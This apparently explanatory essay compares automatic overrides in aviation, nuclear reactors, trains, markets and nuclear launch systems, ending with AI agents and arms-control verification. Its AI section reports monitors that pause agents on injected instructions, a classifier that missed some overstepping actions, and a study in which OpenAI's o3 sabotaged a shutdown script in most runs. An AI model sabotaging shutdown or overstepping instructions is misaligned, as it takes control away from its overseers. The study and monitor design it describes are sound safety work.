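Warship crews switch their guns to automatic because nobody can approve each shot in two seconds. Aviation engineers have also automated decisions that people did have time to make, because pilots and controllers sometimes made them badly. TCAS directs airliners away from each other, and international rules now require pilots to obey it even when a controller orders the opposite. Auto GCAS takes over the controls of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Both systems are strong evidence against always giving a person the final decision. But automatic override can also be dangerous, as when the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes.

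### How TCAS chooses a command

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer that tracks the aircraft around it. According to an FAA booklet on SKYbrary, development began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. After another collision, over California in 1986, Congress required TCAS on larger passenger aircraft.

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, an antenna gives the direction, and successive replies give the closing speed. TCAS doesn't need air traffic control radar, but it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

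The computer then estimates the time to closest approach in seconds:

$$\tau = 3600 \times \frac{r}{v}$$

where $r$ is the distance in nautical miles and $v$ is the closing speed in knots. Two airliners seven miles apart and closing at 718 knots have about 35 seconds left. If one is instead overtaking the other at 100 knots, the same seven miles leave more than four minutes, which is why the engineers chose time over distance as the trigger.

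At normal cruising altitudes, TCAS warns the crew of traffic 48 seconds before the projected closest approach and issues a command at 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. Aircraft that drift together slowly could get dangerously close without reaching these time limits, so TCAS also acts when the distance between them falls below a set minimum.

To choose a command, the computer models a climb and a descent and compares how far apart each would leave the two aircraft. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The software is designed for a pilot who reacts within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet a minute. If the command comes 35 seconds before the closest approach, a crew that responds this way moves about 700 feet by then. One aircraft can therefore avoid the collision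 alone, unless the other moves the same way.

The FAA and the airlines rejected several earlier designs for collision-avoidance systems because frequent false alarms around busy airports would have destroyed crews' trust. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) limits such alarms by giving shorter warnings at low altitude and issuing no climb or descend commands below about 1,000 feet. Safety studies estimated that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but reduce the total by more than 90%.

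### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 leaving Tokyo and a DC-10 arriving from South Korea, were on converging paths. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed the danger but ordered the 747 to descend instead of the DC-10. TCAS then issued a climb command to the 747 and a descend command to the DC-10. The 747's crew followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

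Fullbrook (2002) reported that the two aircraft, which carried 677 people, came within 10 metres of each other, though other estimates are larger. According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, the 747's crew avoided a collision by making a manoeuvre that caused 100 injuries on board.

In a report published in July 2002, Japanese investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, to give TCAS commands precedence over controllers' orders. Earlier that month, two aircraft had collided over southern Germany after TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions.

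### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Controller in Zurich | Boeing crew | Tupolev crew |
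|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Has not warned either crew | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | Starts ordering the Tupolev to descend quickly | Level flight | Prepares to descend |
| 36 | Finishes the order | TCAS command to descend, which the crew obeys | TCAS command to climb, but the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | Repeats the order | Descending | Acknowledges it and keeps descending |
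| 22 | Does not know about the TCAS commands | TCAS command to descend faster, which the crew obeys | Descending |
| 13 | Busy with an Airbus and misses the Boeing's report | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Descending |
| 8 | Still busy with the Airbus | Descending | TCAS command to climb faster; the copilot points it out |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, including 60 passengers on the Tupolev.

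The controller was working alone because his colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

The controller's order came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but it would probably have prevented the collision if neither crew had followed TCAS. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet before it hit the Boeing, so it would have passed well below if the Boeing had stayed level. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found that the aircraft would also have missed each other safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

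Someone therefore had to decide in advance whether TCAS or the controller should have priority. TCAS had better information. It updated its estimates every second, while the controller's screen refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS also coordinated its commands between the two aircraft, and the controller could not see them. The BFU concluded that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

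The Tupolev's copilot did point out the command to climb. The instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had never practised TCAS commands in a simulator, and the rules did not clearly settle the matter:

- One ICAO document warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS command, but it mainly contained technical specifications.
- Another left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority".
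- The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, though it also said that pilots must follow its commands.
- The Tupolev's manual stressed obeying controllers, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS.

ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. Under the new principle, which SKYbrary quotes, pilots must follow a TCAS command "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, unless obeying would create a greater danger, such as stalling or hitting a mountain.

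Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its commands if a crew did the opposite of what it had instructed, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two stayed too close in altitude for a reversal as they descended. According to EUROCONTROL, a modification that existed before the accident would have issued a reversal in time to prevent the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed it. A version that allows more reversals was not ready until 2008.

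### Pilots still disobey

The rule is now clear, but many pilots still do not fly the commands correctly. A EUROCONTROL study of radar data from nine million flight hours over Europe, described in Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?*, classified only 38% of TCAS commands as followed. In 58% of cases the crew either did not follow the command or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, reports that 34% of aircraft moved in the wrong direction.

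Compliance improved markedly 12 seconds after the command, though almost a third of commands were still not flown correctly. But FlightGlobal reports that compliance with climb and descend commands never exceeded 30%, no matter how long they lasted. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, so some failures were weak responses rather than refusals.

The study did not cover why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged it harmless, and others may have reacted slowly or misread the display. Since mid-air collisions between airliners are extremely rare, most of the commands must have involved aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Pilots therefore rarely suffer for ignoring a command, which makes it harder for them to learn to obey when a collision is a real risk.

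A few crews also still follow the controller instead of TCAS. In June 2011 two aircraft, one of them a Germanwings Airbus, came close to colliding near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew began to follow TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

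Aircraft makers have responded by letting the autopilot carry out TCAS commands. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus put this feature on its A380 and A350 partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. The aircraft now climbs or descends unless the pilot takes over, which moves TCAS from level 4 towards level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

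In a study by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, pilots fully complied with collision-avoidance instructions in 68% of the test runs. Automatic execution raised that share but greatly reduced compliance in one difficult case, a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A training programme also improved compliance, so automation is not the only remedy.

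### Auto GCAS and the ground

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a fighter pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a tight turn, and an alarm cannot help an unconscious pilot.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a crash is imminent. If so, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then gives control back to the pilot. According to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a manufacturer-sponsored article, the pilot does not need to do anything but can override the manoeuvre.

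The designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, when a pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already. Because it waits so long, a small error in its map or its prediction could make it act too late.

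Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure before the tests ended in 2010. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in 2014.

Counts of the crashes it has prevented differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* later gave a count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. But Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, counts only one of the three F-22 incidents as a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

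The official count of saves is fairly good evidence because terrain is fixed, so investigators can compare it with the recorded flight path and work out whether the aircraft would have crashed. The Air Force Safety Center does this before confirming a save, which can take up to three months, according to Asia Times. It remains uncertain whether the pilot would have recovered unaided in the last second or two.

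### The software on the Boeing 737 MAX

The larger engines that Boeing put on its 737 airliner made the aircraft tend to pitch up too far in rare conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two of these angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The sensor in use was a badly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). It wrongly reported a steep angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again, until they lost control. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines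 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct any MCAS error. Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that the design followed official guidance that crews would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer and did not understand what was happening. Boeing had not examined how crews would cope with repeated false activations. It had also rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

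The investigators' 89 findings covered the pilots' training, their reporting of earlier faults and the FAA's oversight as well as the software (Bellamy, 2019). The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Pilots could therefore override MCAS, but only if they worked out which switch to use while the system was pushing the nose down. An override that a crew has never heard of offers much weaker protection than one it has practised.

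When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, the plane still had its automatic override, MCAS, but Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagreed. MCAS could also push the nose down only once per event, and never harder than the pilots could counter by pulling back on the controls. These changes made a single sensor fault much less dangerous.

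### When an override is safe

The three systems suggest four conditions for letting a machine override a person. The table also applies them to an automatic nuclear launch.

| Condition | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, reversible action | A climb or descent of several hundred feet | A pull-up lasting seconds | Short pushes that could repeat without limit | Nobody can recall the missiles |
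| Well-defined danger that sensors can measure | Another aircraft's distance, speed and altitude | The ground, from a stored map | A steep wing angle, from one sensor | An attack, which partly depends on the enemy's intentions |
| Frequent testing | Millions of simulations and regular use | 1,670 pull-ups in tests | No study of repeated false activations | No real attack to learn from |
| Cheap false trigger | Brief disruption | A spoiled manoeuvre | A possible crash | Possibly a nuclear war |

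Testing has to continue after a system enters service. Many years after airlines adopted TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) stress-tested the collision-avoidance software on about 8.4 million simulated encounters. Designers had expected most TCAS manoeuvres to move an aircraft less than 300 feet, but in service pilots often moved much further and disrupted controllers' plans. Engineers changed the software to issue fewer commands and smaller corrections. Nobody could refine an automatic nuclear launch system this way, because there might be no chance to correct it after its first real use.

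A needless TCAS climb does little harm when the airspace above is empty, but in a crowded area it could create a new conflict with another aircraft. Passengers without seat belts can also get hurt. These harms are still tiny compared with a collision, so a rule that weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses would have TCAS act on a fairly low probability of danger.

Failing to act also has consequences. If TCAS breaks, controllers still keep aircraft apart, and the BFU notes that airlines could fly for up to ten days without it. Designers can therefore make such a system cautious about acting on doubtful data. This works less well for an automatic launch system meant to retaliate after everyone in authority is dead, because nobody would be left to act if it failed.

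The Überlingen collision also shows that everyone involved must know in advance whose command takes priority and must have practised following it. An override that only some people obey can be worse than none, because those who obey it may collide with those who do not.

Better software could measure danger more accurately and trigger falsely less often, but a mistaken launch would still be irreversible and cause grave harm. Aviation's record therefore supports giving a computer final authority over a climb or a pull-up, but offers little support for giving it that authority over a launch, however good the computer becomes.

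## Automatic shutdown with manual restart

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down automatically and leaves it off until people decide to restart it. Nuclear weapons that disable themselves after too many wrong codes follow the same pattern, called asymmetric automation. Auto GCAS, by contrast, returns control of the fighter to its pilot after an automatic pull-up, and the flight continues.

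### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, and each split releases neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them into the core slows the reaction and withdrawing them speeds it up. In an emergency all the rods drop in at once, which engineers call a *trip* or *scram*.

The protection system automatically shuts down the reactor when a measurement crosses a set limit. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the most common type, the measurements include the neutron level, the coolant's pressure and flow, and the water level in the steam generators. Several separate channels take the same measurements. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering (CE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a design with four identical channels, each taking ten to sixteen measurements.

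Many plants trip automatically when two of four channels signal an emergency. The table shows why, assuming that each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of falsely signaling an emergency and the same chance of missing a real one, and that the channels share no faults.

| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of a needless trip | Chance of a missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
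| Either of two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Both of two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Two of three | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| Two of four | 6 in 1 million | 4 in 1 billion |

Shutting down when any two of four channels signal an emergency makes missed emergencies extremely rare without causing many needless shutdowns. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing and still have a two-of-three system.

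In Westinghouse plants, the channels feed two separate sets of logic circuits, each controlling its own circuit breaker. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, opening either breaker cuts the power to the rod drives. Magnets then release the rods, which fall into the core. A power failure also releases the rods and shuts down the reactor.

US regulations require much of this. CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50* reproduces the current text, under which the protection system must start automatically, no single failure may disable it, and it must go into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power. It must also be separate enough from the ordinary controls to keep working when they have a fault.

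### Why the machine has to act first

Operators usually don't have time to diagnose the problem. *H. B. Robinson Unit 2 Chapter 15 Overtemperature ΔT Trip Event Analysis* (Gottula, 1988) simulated accidents at a plant in South Carolina. When the turbine suddenly stopped taking steam, the rods began to fall after 15.5 seconds, by which time power had risen to about 117.5%. When a group of rods withdrew by mistake, the trip came after 27.2 seconds. In both cases the safety ratio, which measures how far the fuel is from overheating, fell to 1.19, just above the limit of 1.17. Even a short delay for human approval could have used up that margin.

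Operators can also shut down the reactor manually. They did this at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida on 13 August 2026, after three control rods fell into the core while the reactor was at full power, according to WPTV's *Saint Lucie Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1 manually shut down* (2026).

Sometimes the manual trip is the backup for the automatic one. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system ordered a trip but both breakers failed to open, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The automatic signal used only one coil in each breaker, while the manual button also used a second. *Issue 115*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the NRC then required the automatic signal to use the second coil as well. A separate rule required an independent system to stop the turbine and supply cooling water if the trip failed.

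Neither a manual nor an automatic command can shut down a reactor if the control rods cannot move. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1980, operators pressed the trip buttons and 76 of the 185 rods stayed partly withdrawn, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. Two more attempts left 59 and then 47 rods partly out. An automatic trip inserted the rest 14 minutes after the first attempt. Water trapped in a drain system had kept the rods from inserting fully, and the automatic trip probably succeeded because some of that water had drained by then.

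### Who may raise the power

In US nuclear plants, only licensed operators may work the controls, which federal regulations (eCFR) define as equipment that directly affects a reactor's power level or reactivity (its tendency to gain or lose power). The rule covers both raising and lowering power, but the protection system can shut the reactor down without an operator. Operators must withdraw the control rods to restart it.

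The rule still allows some automation. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, operators withdraw the shutdown rods by hand before starting the reactor. Once it is running, an automatic system can move the control rods in either direction to keep the coolant at the right temperature. The system can therefore raise the power slightly, within limits.

Some accounts say that certain plants disabled automatic withdrawal of control rods while keeping automatic insertion, but the evidence is mixed. In 1979 Westinghouse warned the NRC that if a rod fell into the core near a neutron detector, the detector would read too low and the automatic system might withdraw other rods too far. Clark (1983), an NRC official, explained in a letter to the owner of an Oregon plant that the affected plants had to use manual control above 90% power or keep their control rods almost fully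 withdrawn. Manual control also stopped automatic insertion, so this restriction differed from the one in those accounts. Plants could drop it once they had done an approved safety analysis.

Gottula's analysis of the Robinson plant comes closer, because it assumed that the automatic system could not withdraw rods. That assumption fits the accounts but does not prove that anyone disconnected the withdrawal circuit, and the practice was clearly not universal.

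The newest regulations let automated systems do more to raise a reactor's power. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows these plants to adjust their output to electricity demand if an operator, an automated control system or a cautious protection system can immediately refuse an unsafe request. Only one of the three is required, so software may both raise the power and check that the increase is safe.

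### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows what can happen when people are free to switch off automatic protection. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds of a problem with its water supply, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it had closed.

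About two minutes later, emergency pumps automatically began adding roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the coolant's pressure. They had been trained not to let the tank fill up, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The reactor was losing coolant, and about half the core melted.

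A presidential commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The NRC later told operators of similar plants to generally keep the emergency cooling pumps running until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could stop the pumps only after checking a measurement that would have revealed the problem at Three Mile Island.

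### Stock markets and trains

US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. Regulators introduced the first of these *circuit breakers* after the crash of October 1987, and the current version halted trading four times in March 2020. The halt gives investors time to check the news and change their orders. Trading then resumes on a schedule, without anyone having to decide that it is safe, so both the stop and the restart are automatic.

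Trains are a better example of automatic shutdown with manual restart. In September 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, was texting when his train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required *positive train control* on many US lines. The system calculates how much distance a train needs to slow down, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. The driver then has to reset the brakes before the train can continue.

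The distance needed to slow from speed $v$ to speed $u$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2 - u^2}{2a}$$

where $a$ is the rate of braking. In 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, where the limit was 50, and eight people died. If a train brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.7 kilometres to make that reduction, so the system has to act well before the driver reaches the curve.

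### The threshold for an automatic stop

The earlier comparison of false alarms and misses explains why these systems stop automatically. Triggering has the lower expected loss when $p$, the probability that the danger is real, exceeds $L_{\text{false}}/(L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}})$, where $L_{\text{false}}$ is the loss from a false trigger and $L_{\text{miss}}$ is the loss from failing to trigger when the danger is real.

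The 0.1% threshold in the earlier reactor example is right if a needless trip costs $1 million in lost electricity and a missed emergency costs about $1 billion, as the Three Mile Island cleanup did. If a missed emergency could cost $200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the threshold falls to about 0.0005%. These figures leave out the strain each trip puts on the plant, which is one reason engineers still try to avoid needless trips.

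A false trigger for nuclear retaliation could start a war that would otherwise not happen, while missing a real attack loses only what an immediate launch would have achieved. If the false trigger is 100 times worse, the threshold for launching is a 99% chance that the attack is real, which even the two fully independent sensors in the earlier example would not reach. A strategist who thought the two errors equally bad would still need a 50% chance, far more than a single sensor could provide.

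The threshold shows when to act, but not whether a person should check first. Suppose a person correctly rejects a share $g$ of false alarms, but wrongly rejects a share $m$ of real ones or responds to them too late. The check is worth having when

$$(1-p)\,g\,L_{\text{false}} > p\,m\,L_{\text{miss}}$$

The next table assumes that 9% of alarms are real and that the person catches 90% of false alarms but fails on 10% of real ones. Losses are in arbitrary units.

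| Decision | $L_{\text{false}}$ | $L_{\text{miss}}$ | Loss the check prevents | Loss the check causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Nuclear retaliation | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 0.009 |

Requiring human approval makes a missile force safer, but it would make a reactor more dangerous by delaying an emergency shutdown. Restarting the reactor can wait for a person, because the delay only loses electricity output and gives engineers time to find out what went wrong.

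### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, roughly 6% of the reactor's full heat output immediately after shutdown. At Fukushima, the operating reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three cores melted.

Automatic equipment protection can also cause power grids to fail. In August 2003 a relay in Ohio responded to a heavy load as if it were a fault and disconnected a major line, which pushed the load onto other lines. More lines and power plants then disconnected automatically, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

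Automatic restart can also be sensible. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning, so utilities fit switches that restore power within seconds. In dry weather, Californian utilities disable this feature in areas at risk of wildfire, where restoring power to a fallen line could do much more harm by starting a fire.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confused crew in control. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Even a train may be safer if it keeps moving. In 1972 the crew of a burning Japanese express followed their rules and stopped inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, where 30 people died. The railway later changed its rules so that a burning train would leave a tunnel before stopping.

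People can also trigger a shutdown, deliberately or unintentionally. In August 2023 someone broadcast a simple radio signal that stopped about 20 trains in Poland. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that day. Critics thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

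A ballistic missile has no safe state to return to after launch. Test missiles carry explosives that officers can set off by radio if something goes wrong. Around 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed similar devices for deployed missiles, to destroy any launched by accident or without authorisation. The main objection is that an enemy who learned the signal could destroy the missiles in flight. Automatic safeguards against a mistaken launch therefore have to work before the missile leaves, as the locks on the weapons do.

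### Automatic stops for AI systems

AI developers have begun to build automatic stops into agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as using websites or editing code. When OpenAI released its web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it described a separate monitor that pauses the agent if a page seems to contain hidden instructions from an attacker. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent also pauses if the user stops watching.

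OpenAI reported that after an update the monitor caught 99% of one set of test attacks, and that 90% of its warnings were correct. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary browsing than in a test, so a larger share of pauses in real use would be false alarms. That is acceptable if a pause takes a few seconds and a successful attack could empty a bank account. If an attack is 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary pause, the agent should pause even when the probability of an attack is only 0.01%.

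Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, comes closer to the reactor pattern. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second model checks risky actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user's permission, and it resumes working alone once the user approves an action. Anthropic reported that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A reactor regulator would not accept that miss rate, but Anthropic was comparing the system with letting the agent run unchecked. It also found that users approved 93% of permission requests, so asking a person every time might not be much safer.

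Chatbots use automatic stops too. In September 2025, Anthropic used filters with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to interrupt conversations that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Because the filters sometimes stopped harmless conversations, users could choose to restart a stopped conversation, but only with an older, less capable model.

A stop also has to work when the AI system has a reason to avoid it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. The script was on the same computer the model controlled. The reactor rule that separates protection from ordinary control suggests a better design, in which a separate system that the agent cannot change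 cuts off its access to its tools.

Even a reliable stop cannot undo an email or a payment that has already gone out, so Operator asks the user to confirm such actions before it takes them.

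## Checking limits on automation and limits on capability

Inspectors can check limits on missiles by counting warheads or measuring radiation. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could choose one of the other side's deployed missiles and count its warheads. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked identical from the outside to the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

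No instrument can detect a line of code that skips the human. A launch system that waits for a leader's approval and one that stops waiting after four minutes can use the same silos, cables and screens. An inspector who read the code would still have to confirm that the system was running it and that nobody would change it after the visit. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), a group of academics who want limits on military robots, calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option.

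Much of arms control has no verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University reviewed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The figure does not measure how often governments kept their unchecked promises. But such promises are fairly normal, so we also need to ask how much harm a secret breach would do.

### Four measures

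The table compares three limits by the signs a breach leaves, how intrusive inspections would have to be to find them, the *breakout time* (how long a party needs to go from compliance to a significant breach), and the effect of an undetected breach.

| Measure | Keep a person's approval in a nuclear launch | Deploy no more than 100 missile launchers | Train no AI model above an agreed size |
|---|---|---|---|
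| Observable signs | Almost none if the approval step is software; crews and keys if it is not | Silos, construction work and test flights | Chip purchases, buildings and power use, though other computing work looks similar |
| Intrusiveness | Inspectors would need some of a country's most secret code and procedures | Satellites can do most of the work | Inspectors in commercial data centres, or devices attached to the chips |
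| Breakout time | Possibly hours, if engineers have prepared the change | Years for new silos | Weeks with a large site already running, many months without one |
| Undetected breach | More risk of accidental war for everyone, including the cheat | A few extra launchers matter little | A lead that rivals may notice too late |

Suppose a country's launch software fires only if the sensors confirm an attack and the leader approves. A programmer could add an exception that lets it also fire if the leader doesn't answer within four minutes. This would move the system from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, and might take only a few lines of code. Testing the change properly would take much longer, but engineers could test it in secret and keep the new version ready for a crisis. The breakout time would then be the time needed to install it.

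Now suppose that the same country has promised not to train any AI model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made companies report their training runs. The time needed to break the promise is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the speed of each chip and $u$ the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours.

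| Chips available | Time to finish the forbidden run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 5,000 | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A country with no large AI computing site has to build one first. xAI says it set up its first 100,000-chip site in Memphis in 122 days, but it used an empty factory and could buy the chips. A new building with its own power supply usually takes more than a year. Construction therefore accounts for most of the breakout time under a capability cap on AI, meaning the time a country would need to exceed the cap. A country that already owns 100,000 chips no longer needs that construction time.

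Breaking a limit on automation can also take a long time if the human steps are physical. Replacing American missile crews with automated systems, for example, would require new equipment at every underground launch centre, as well as contractors, tests and retraining, and a foreign intelligence service might notice any of these. A government that wanted others to believe its promise could keep the human steps in separate hardware, though this would not protect the earlier stages, which already rely heavily on software.

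### The treaty that banned automatic reloading

At least one arms control treaty limited a form of automation. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, capped US and Soviet defences against each other's long-range missiles. Article V also banned developing, testing or deploying "automatic or semi-automatic or other similar systems for rapid reload" of ABM launchers.

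The clause banned automatic reloading to protect the limit on launchers, not to keep a human decision in place. Each country could have 100 launchers in each of two areas, later reduced to one area. A machine that reloaded a launcher within minutes would have let it fire several interceptors during a single attack, making 100 launchers as useful as several hundred. The ban is therefore a weaker precedent for keeping people in charge than its wording suggests, but it is still a useful test of whether one government can see what another has automated.

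The State Department (1972) explained the checking arrangements when it sent the treaty to President Nixon. Each country would watch the other with its own satellites and other "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with these or to hide things deliberately. If one government saw something suspicious, it could raise it in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the other could volunteer an explanation. The treaty gave neither country the right to inspect the other's sites.

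The satellites could see a lot. *ABM Launch Preparations* (1983), a CIA photo analysis, reported that crews at the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan had raised interceptor canisters at their launch positions and opened the doors of a test silo. American intelligence also reportedly saw the Soviets reload two launchers there and fire one of them again, taking about two hours each time.

It was hard to decide whether two hours was "rapid" because the treaty did not define the word. American negotiators had reportedly told the Soviets that it meant a "strategically significant" time, and that existing launchers, which they then thought might take as little as 15 minutes to reload, could stay. SALT II, a later treaty on offensive missiles, repeated the ban for ICBM launchers, again without a definition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, the informal American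 view was that this clause covered anything under 24 hours. Two hours would therefore be rapid under SALT II but not by the negotiators' earlier standard. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, signed in 1987, President Reagan described the reloading as "an ambiguous situation". By 1990 Washington had largely dropped the complaint, having seen no reloading since 1983.

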